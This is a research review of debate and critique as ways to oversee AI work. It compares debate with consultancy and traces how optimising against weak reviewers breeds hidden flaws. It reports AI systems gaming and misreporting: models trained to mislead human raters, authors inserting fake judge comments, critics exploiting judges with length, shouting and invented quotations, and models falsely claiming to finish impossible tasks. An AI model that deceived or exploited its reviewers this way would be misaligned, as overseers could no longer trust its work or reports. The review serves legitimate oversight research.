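In a debate, each side can respond to the other before the judge decides, whereas nobody argues the other side when a critic gives a judge a list of critiques. Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can often ask questions. Researchers typically use questions with one right and one wrong answer, so a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. In a debate, each side defends one of the answers, while in consultancy the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time.

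### Stories the judge could not read

The first experiments, by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022, found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used longer debates. The debaters, mostly from a university debating team, could read all of a science fiction story. The judge had never read it and saw only the arguments and short quotations, which the software confirmed were genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for one answer.

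Judges believed dishonest human consultants 40% of the time. Since about half of the consultants were honest, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% implies that they believed honest ones about 88% of the time. If consultants were right nine times in ten and judges behaved the same way, judges would be right about 85% of the time, slightly more often than in the debates, but would still accept 40% of the wrong answers. Debate's advantage in overall accuracy therefore depends partly on how often the consultant is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy, but few people use a model that is wrong half the time.

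When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did no better with debate (78% correct) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 rarely quoted useful new evidence and was bad at defending wrong answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. Human judges were then right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy.

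Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and found smaller gains over consultancy. One likely reason is that debaters who have a text hidden from the judge can give the judge evidence the judge could not otherwise get. Forcing consultants to defend answers they would not have chosen may also make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice.

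### Answers the judge can see

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both of these possible explanations. A model called the proposer writes a solution and argues for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees and argues for its own view. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends the same kind of solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it matched the target grid exactly.

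The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of those verdicts that were right and R is the share of such solutions that the judge recognised. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If three-quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 43%.

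The missed-flaw rates below follow from the published error counts. They are approximate, because some runs covered slightly different solutions.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (points) | Missed-flaw rate, consultancy | Missed-flaw rate, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 49% | 22% |
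| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 38% | 43% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairings, by roughly 7 to 16 points. The low end of that range comes from the larger Qwen pairing, whose gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. If debate helped the other two pairings, the gain was no more than about 3 to 5 points.

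Most of debate's improvement over consultancy came from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions. The share of correct solutions they rejected was already low and changed little. Even with debate, judges passed between 22% and 47% of the wrong solutions, while rejecting at most about 12% of the correct ones. In the hardware-code tests, by contrast, most models rejected sound code more often than they passed faulty code. The debate results are also not what one would expect from claim (b), that showing bad work is bad is easier than showing good work is good. As in the hardware-code tests, though, the two rates depend on how suspicious the judge is.

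### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the three pairings from the other two:

- The critic has to be better at classifying solutions than the judge is when it sees the solution alone.
- The judge has to check what the critic says instead of only summarising it.

In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at judging solutions than at producing them, as Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation predicts. It solved 60 to 74% of the problems and judged 76 to 91% of solutions correctly. Approving every solution would have been right about as often as the model solved the problems, so its judgments added information. But this advantage does not explain which pairings gained, because the two that gained nothing also had it. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had little to learn from it.

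To measure the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the code. In the three successful pairings, judges had done their own checking in 78 to 100% of correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge checked 67 to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31% with one. No person has verified these labels, but modest labelling errors would not explain so large a drop.

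One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. For three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program wrongly accepted any total from 3 upwards. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the solution without a debate, it worked through the examples in the problem, added one easy case and approved the program. In the debate, the critic explained why the program's minimum was too low. The judge checked this argument and then tried n = 3 and s = 3, which neither debater had suggested. It rejected the program after finding that it produced a tree with the wrong total.

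In a failed debate, the critic pointed out that a four-line program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table stating that the program had a special case for zero and printed the right answer, but the code had no such case. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence, even though the critic's counterexample could be checked in a few seconds. The critic had, however, misstated what the program would print.

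Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough by itself. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones.

### One critique did most of the work

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in the successful pairings. In 94 to 99% of cases, the judge reached the same verdict whether it saw the full debate or only the solution and the critic's first statement. On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues also added a second consultant to test whether more argument of any kind would help. The second consultant did not significantly improve the larger Qwen judge's accuracy and made the smaller judge less accurate.

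For labelling answers like these, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of debate at a lower cost. But the critics had chosen their own side, and their objections were usually right. Rebuttals could matter more against a critic trying to mislead the judge, and they may also be useful when developers train models through debate.

The critic helped a stronger judge less. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B model as judge, debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, or to a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler prompt, because scores with consultancy rose while scores with debate barely changed. In the successful pairings, judges that saw the critic scored within three points of the critic itself. Debate brought them up to the critic's level but not beyond it, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well.

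The tests that define a correct answer can be faulty. In earlier experiments on another set of programming tasks, BigCodeBench, judges seemed to approve 90% of wrong solutions after a debate and 30% when they saw the solution alone. The researchers traced this to errors in the benchmark. One task was to produce a series of dates that included the start and end dates, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge approved them. An automated review found possible problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

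### People with mistaken beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study with human judges, covering 507 decisions across five experiments. The decisions concerned scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants in each experiment began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

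The main comparison involves 172 of the participants. Among the 92 who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among those who read a debate.

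The nineteen-to-four split is good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive, because with 92 people it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 47% to 67%, which includes the rate expected from guessing. The debate group finished about nine points ahead of the consultancy group, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance in samples this small. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

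People's verdicts were more accurate when they were more confident. Across the experiments in which people judged a claim after reading a debate about it, judgements made with a reported confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements. Only 28% of judgements met that threshold.

The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Among judges given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly, so the debates could correct few of their answers and could lead them to abandon correct ones. The researchers also instructed some AI judges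 to hold false beliefs, to imitate mistaken people. If those judges kept their false beliefs after a debate, they may partly have been following instructions.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues tested voting without discussion by grouping their participants' existing answers into 72 panels of three and taking the majority verdict. The panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%. If three people are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, their majority will be right 64.8% of the time, so these panels did about as well as independent judges would.

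Reaching 95% accuracy by majority vote would take about 65 independent judges per question. But a larger panel would be more likely to choose the wrong answer on questions that most people get wrong after the debate.

When participants discussed the debate in small groups, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Accuracy improved by about three points among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, but the change was not significant.

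Panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 also did badly at discussion. The copies had been given opposing beliefs, so their accuracy began near 50%. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In discussions that did not require consensus, a judge that disagreed with the other two was more likely to give way if it was right (25.8%) than if it was wrong (17.7%). Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, but these judges also had different personas, so the experiment can't show whether the mixture of models caused the improvement. Increasing panels from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy.

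### Easy flaws or hidden evidence?

In the experiments with hidden stories, much of the benefit of debate must have come from the evidence it gave the judge. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies where the judge reached the wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a crucial piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the passage. This is similar to claim (a), that checking a flaw is easier than finding it, because a genuine quotation lets the judge check the flaw. But the judge could not have found that flaw without the story, however hard they tried, so the gain also reflects the value of access to the text.

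The experiments on code and logic test (a) better because the judge could see the whole problem and solution, so the critic could help only by noticing something the judge had overlooked or by explaining it. The critic's objections led judges to reject many more wrong solutions, which supports (a) for judges that are willing and able to check. The benefit almost disappeared once the judge was as strong as the critic, as one would expect if the judge could then find most of the same flaws itself.

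Participants in the experiment on scientific topics had less to check, because they could not look anything up and the debaters did not have to provide verified quotations. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, one side described Concorde's commercial service and the other replied that no such aircraft had functionally existed. A reader who had never heard of Concorde could only decide which side sounded more believable. This may help explain why accuracy was 58% in this experiment, compared with 84 to 88% when debaters could quote from a story. The judges, questions and debaters also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quotations.

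Debate could also work because truth is easier to defend, even when the judge can't check a point. Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and that this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate. This is some of the best evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the debates used verified quotations.

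In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral and other contested questions, which have no agreed answer. Models won more debates when they defended the view they had previously given as their own. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated the ones a model had made against its own view as clearer and more relevant. When one side spoke second in every round, the judge also favoured that side. A judge may therefore favour a side because it argues well or speaks last, even if it is wrong.

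### When the critic agrees

Most debate experiments require the opponent to disagree, so they can't show what a judge should conclude when the opponent agrees. Elasky and colleagues let critics agree, and the published counts show how often the critics were right to do so.

| Proposer and critic | Wrong solutions before review | Wrong among those the critic endorsed | Wrong among those the critic rejected |
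| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 26% | 9% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 12% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 26% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 32% | 21% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35% | 19% | 67% |

A critic's objection was usually strong evidence that a solution was wrong, but agreement was much weaker evidence that it was right, reducing the odds of an error by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5. Critics who agreed had explicitly considered the solution and declared it correct, so their agreement is probably stronger evidence than the silence of a critic who has stopped objecting.

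Critics often endorsed a wrong solution because they had accepted the proposer's way of looking at the problem. Claude Opus found this in at least 85% of the mistaken endorsements it reviewed. In a pilot on mathematics, a proposer misinterpreted a question about sharing candy among 25 students and answered 300. The critic checked the arithmetic, called the derivation sound and agreed with the answer, without questioning the proposer's interpretation.

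An opponent's failure to answer a claim is also unreliable evidence that the claim is true. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges trusted claims more when the opponent failed to refute them, which would explain why debaters won with fewer quotations than consultants used. But in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 21% the honest debater had not responded to the other side's arguments. A false claim may therefore go unanswered even when the opponent has the evidence to refute it.

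Qwen3.5-122B, the critic with the lowest error rate among the solutions it endorsed, reduced the odds of an error by a factor of about 3.5. Cutting the share of wrong solutions from 26% to 1% would require a factor of about 35. Three critics this accurate could achieve that if their errors were independent, but three copies that interpret a problem as the proposer did would tend to endorse the same mistakes.

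## What happens when work is optimised to pass review

Most of the missed-flaw rates reported so far come from work that was not optimised to pass review. Optimising work through training or selection changes which flaws it contains, so those rates may not apply to it.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 programs. 600 are sound, 200 have a visible flaw that the reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 200 have a hidden flaw that the reviewer catches 10% of the time. The reviewer passes all 600 sound programs, 20 programs with visible flaws, and 180 programs with hidden flaws. Developers then retrain the system to imitate the programs that passed, so its next 1,000 programs have the same mix as those 800, and the process repeats.

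| Batch | Sound | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw | Missed-flaw rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 600 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Second | 750 | 25 | 225 | 82% |
| Third | 785 | 3 | 212 | 89% |

The reviewer still catches each kind of flaw as often as before, but almost all the remaining flaws are the kind it rarely catches. Someone who still relied on the original 50% would expect about 12% of the programs passed from the third batch to be flawed, when in fact about 20% are.

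The programs still improve in this example, because sound ones pass slightly more often than those with hidden flaws. If the reviewer also rejected 20% of sound programs, those with hidden flaws would pass more often than sound ones, and after ten rounds more than half of the programs would have a hidden flaw. False alarms barely affect how strongly a single clean review indicates that a program is sound, but they can determine which kind of program training rewards.

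Selection can have this effect without any training. If a system can't solve a problem but can submit ten independent attempts to a reviewer who catches 90% of wrong answers, there is a 65% chance that at least one wrong answer will pass.

In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, and a weaker model judged and scored them. On ten programming questions, picking the highest-scoring solution from larger samples raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of chosen solutions that were correct. On visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so selecting by a weak judge's scores isn't always harmful. Showing the judge a critique of each solution prevented the drop in correctness on the programming questions. Selecting the most effective critiques made almost no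 further difference. The main experiments covered only 28 questions.

Selection can only choose among solutions the system already produces, but training can also teach it tricks it would almost never have tried at first.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting mistakes in the evaluation instead of doing the task well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for it in training based on human feedback (RLHF). They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the answers, the reward came from a model that predicted people's ratings. For the programs, the reward came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

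People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per story question and ten minutes per program, and could run the programs on their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Missed-flaw rate before training | After training | Change in approval (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 |
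| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 |

The answers were hardly more likely to be correct after training. The missed-flaw rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so their increase does not come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

The trained models' answers contained more plausible invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, and its error was easier to find. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved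 and wrong answers misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the model supplying the rewards for the story questions had never seen the stories. The model being trained saw only the opening of each story, and 86 to 88% of these excerpts did not contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore learn to write convincing answers, but rarely correct ones.

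The researchers repeated the training with chatbot ratings, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two settings. The programming task had similar problems, since about a third of the prompts were cut short, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

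In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team argued that cutting text short is common in practice. They had withheld the stories to imitate people who lack the time to check long documents. Some reviewers do lack that time, but most developers would try to give the model being trained enough information to answer. The original study therefore shows that training can raise the rate at which people miss flaws when the reward can't distinguish true answers from plausible ones, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training does so.

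### Training against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can prevent reward hacking when an AI judge supplies the rewards, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The team, at Google DeepMind, used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. Training with a critic worked as follows:

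1. A model playing Alice solves a problem and explains the solution.
2. The same model, playing Bob, reads the solution and criticises it.
3. A weaker judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. Training updates the model in both roles but never changes the judge.

The comparison condition left out Bob. A third condition based the reward on the true answer, which gives a rough ceiling for the other two. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

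The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If π is the share of flawed solutions, m the missed-flaw rate, a the false-alarm rate and q the share of solutions the judge passes, then

MCC = (1 − m − a) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))).

For example, if 30% of solutions are flawed, a judge that misses 30% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones scores 0.61. If training raises the missed-flaw rate to 70%, the score drops to 0.25.

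Without Bob, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training, and Alice's reward kept rising even after her accuracy peaked and began to decline. With Bob, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on true answers.

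The two-point difference probably understates the practical benefit. Finding the peak requires the true answers, and developers who need an AI judge usually don't have them. Without Bob, they could easily train past the peak and not notice. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The results come from four training runs with Bob, three without him and one with true answers.

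Training without Bob produced some crude tricks. Alice began to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Such tricks may spread easily because they work on almost any problem. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the data, the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical ability did.

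### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments with no limit on critique length, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they may also have stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

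Even with the limits, Bob's behaviour was far from ideal. The standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended only on persuading the judge that Alice was wrong. He conceded often early in training but rarely later. Some critiques identified steps Alice had skipped, while others complained about ambiguous wording in the problem or declared in capital letters that the solution had a catastrophic flaw.

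Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only Alice's first answer after training, so they don't mind if Bob, the critic, lies, as long as Alice improves. But if Bob is going to review finished work, improving Alice isn't enough, because a critic who objects to almost everything gives little information about which work is flawed.

A second critique or rebuttal can matter more in training than in a single debate. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 visible words. Bob then often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, the judge's MCC was more stable and her own accuracy improved, although she also resorted to capital letters and accusations. Her reply made no difference with the standard judge.

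Researchers disagree about whether Bob needs training. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training Alice against a fixed critic worked no better than training her without one. Arcadia Alignment found that an unoptimised critic gave nearly all the benefit. The results may differ because Alice can learn a fixed critic's weaknesses over many rounds of training, but has much less opportunity to do so when the critic only selects among 50 solutions.

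The mathematics task also reduced the advantage of looking for flaws. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Alice may have reached the right answer despite a wrong step, so a judge who finds one may still have to solve the problem independently.

### When spurious objections win

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment, but its judge became less reliable during training. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn version, the critic first agreed that a solution appeared correct and then attacked it in the final turn, when the author could no longer reply.

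| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Easier, and largely within the model's ability at the start |
| Length limit | 50 to 150 words for critiques | 768 tokens for each piece of text, roughly 550 words |
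| Debate runs | Four, pooled | One random seed for each version |
| Judge during training | Stable for much longer | More and more false alarms |
| Author's accuracy | Rose, then held steady | Rose |

Wells and colleagues blame the critic's behaviour mainly on two of their rules: the critic always gained by persuading the judge to reject the solution, and it spoke last. But the main version of the DeepMind experiment had both rules, so they can't explain the different outcomes alone. The length limit is a more likely explanation, because the DeepMind critic also dominated the debates before its length was limited. The stronger judge and harder problems may also have helped. No experiment has changed these features one at a time. When Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B as the judge as well, false alarms rose more slowly.

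The author's solutions improved even though the judge usually rejected them. This is possible because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still get a higher reward on average. A judge can therefore be good enough to train an author even if it reviews individual solutions poorly. Accuracy also rose without a critic, though by less with the weaker judge, so this experiment doesn't show whether debate prevents the later decline that Kenton and colleagues saw.

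### Errors in automated research

AI companies hope to use AI agents for alignment research, including research into whether the next generation of agents is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI argue that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The argument runs as follows:

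1. Safety research includes judgements that people often get wrong, such as whether a model's behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour in use.
2. Training agents on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't.
3. Agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested what the test is for.
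4. Agents that share training data, methods and assumptions will tend to make the same errors, so many studies may provide little more evidence than one.
5. Science usually corrects its mistakes through later work, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Shared assumptions can greatly increase the chance that several papers are all wrong. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If there is a 5% chance that they all rely on the same false assumption, one that would make every paper's conclusion wrong, the chance is at least 5%.

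Researchers have tested parts of this argument. The experiments on mathematics and programming show that optimising against a weak reviewer can produce more errors that the reviewer misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models' errors were more strongly correlated when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised scoring models with general language models and found that the general models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model.

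Work that exploits one reviewer may also fool others. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against AI judges that reason before giving a score. The models learned to write adversarial answers, which also scored well with a stronger judge and on a widely used benchmark. In such cases, a second reviewer would add much less protection than its record on ordinary work suggests.

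However, AI reviewers' misses are only partly correlated. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst 30, but all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also accumulate when reviewers pool their findings. The seven errors that every reviewer missed were all omissions. If developers trained an author to satisfy this whole panel, the errors left in its work would probably be omissions.

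Nobody has yet measured whether experts miss more errors in AI-written safety research than in comparable human research, or whether assessments based on the AI-written research are more overconfident. Bowkis and colleagues cite results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such a task in 29% of samples. These results show that models produce misleading work, but Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They propose an experiment in which one team hides errors in a body of research and another looks for them with AI assistance.

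The best experimental reply is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. They judged the methods by benchmark scores, not by people's opinions of the research. To make gaming harder, they required each agent to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once and had a separate monitor check its code. They also used an additional benchmark, hidden from the agents, to test whether the improvements carried over.

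The top method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark, and improvements also carried over to larger models. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, as one would expect if they had exploited that benchmark's weaknesses. The experiment shows that well-chosen, varied tests can keep optimisation useful, but someone still has to decide whether the benchmarks measure the right thing. The researchers also deliberately avoided the hard-to-judge questions that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

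Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), takes some comfort in other sciences facing similar problems of evaluation. These problems also slow the automation of other valuable research, so companies have strong reasons to solve them. But Carlsmith notes that mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and that solutions could arrive too late if AI capabilities research is automated before other fields are.

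## What happened to reviewed work in use

Experimenters can count the errors a reviewer misses only if they already know where the errors are. Once reviewed work is in use, other people examine it for their own reasons and sometimes find errors that the authors and reviewers all missed.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof came with about 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees. In 2003, after about four years, their head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published a shortened version in 2005.

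The referees' 99% expressed their confidence rather than a measured error rate, because they had no record of similar cases to base it on. Their admission about the calculations was more useful, because it showed where doubt remained. Hales organised a project to write out the whole proof, including the calculations, in a form that proof assistants could check. In 2010, while the project was under way, Hales and five colleagues published a list of errors in the original published proof. The project finished in 2014, and the proof assistants accepted the result. The conjecture is therefore true, as the referees had believed, provided that the formal statement says what Kepler meant.

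Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, examined the programs behind a proof that *Communications in Mathematical Physics* published in 2025. Zheng found 11 defects that affected the proof, and gave exact counterexamples, which anyone can recompute, to several of the bounds that the programs relied on. The counterexamples show that the published calculations do not prove the theorem, but they don't refute it, and it may well be true.

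Experts' mistakes can also survive in the material used to test AI. According to *Theorist Toolbox*, a substantial fraction of the original problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark written by mathematicians, contained errors, and Epoch AI released a corrected version.

### Mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. About half were unverified at release, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts made up about 2%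 of the release.

A closer examination of 11 OpenAI preprints that claimed progress on central problems found far more mistakes. Nie and colleagues reviewed them with OSVerify, which looks for possible errors and then checks each one separately. It found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. Human experts confirmed these mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. The main conclusions of all 11 preprints survived revision.

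OpenAI's internal review missed flaws in the proofs in all 11 preprints, but it passed no preprint with a false main result. Whether it failed therefore depends on whether it was meant to establish that the proofs were correct or only that the main results were true. A mathematician who only wants to cite the main theorem might be content with a true result, but one who wants to reuse a lemma from the middle of the proof needs the proof to be correct.

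The result for these 11 preprints doesn't show how common mistakes are in the other manuscripts, because the reviewers picked preprints about prominent problems. OSVerify is also useful on human-written work. Nie and colleagues report that it found mistakes in papers that leading journals had published or were considering, and that the authors revised those papers.

Liu reports that a mathematician named Tang used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer. OSVerify found a major error that an earlier AI review had missed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the repaired proof.

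### Twelve clean reviews of one proof

The Manin constant is a number associated with an elliptic curve, and Yuri Manin conjectured that for certain curves it is always 1 or −1. The conjecture had been open for more than 50 years when Chi, Liu and Nie proved it with extensive help from AI in *On The Manin Constant* (2026). In an early attempt, AI agents claimed to have solved the problem, but the authors noticed that the agents had proved only a weaker statement. The authors could see this by comparing the final statement with the conjecture, without having to find an error in the argument.

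A later mistake was harder to spot. Chi ran 12 independent checks on a draft of the full proof, using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and none reported a mistake. Liu then ran OSVerify with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra, and found a false claim that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers. The claim affected three places in the proof, and OSVerify suggested a fix. A further run with GPT-6 Astra found nothing else. According to Nie and colleagues, people had also missed the mistake.

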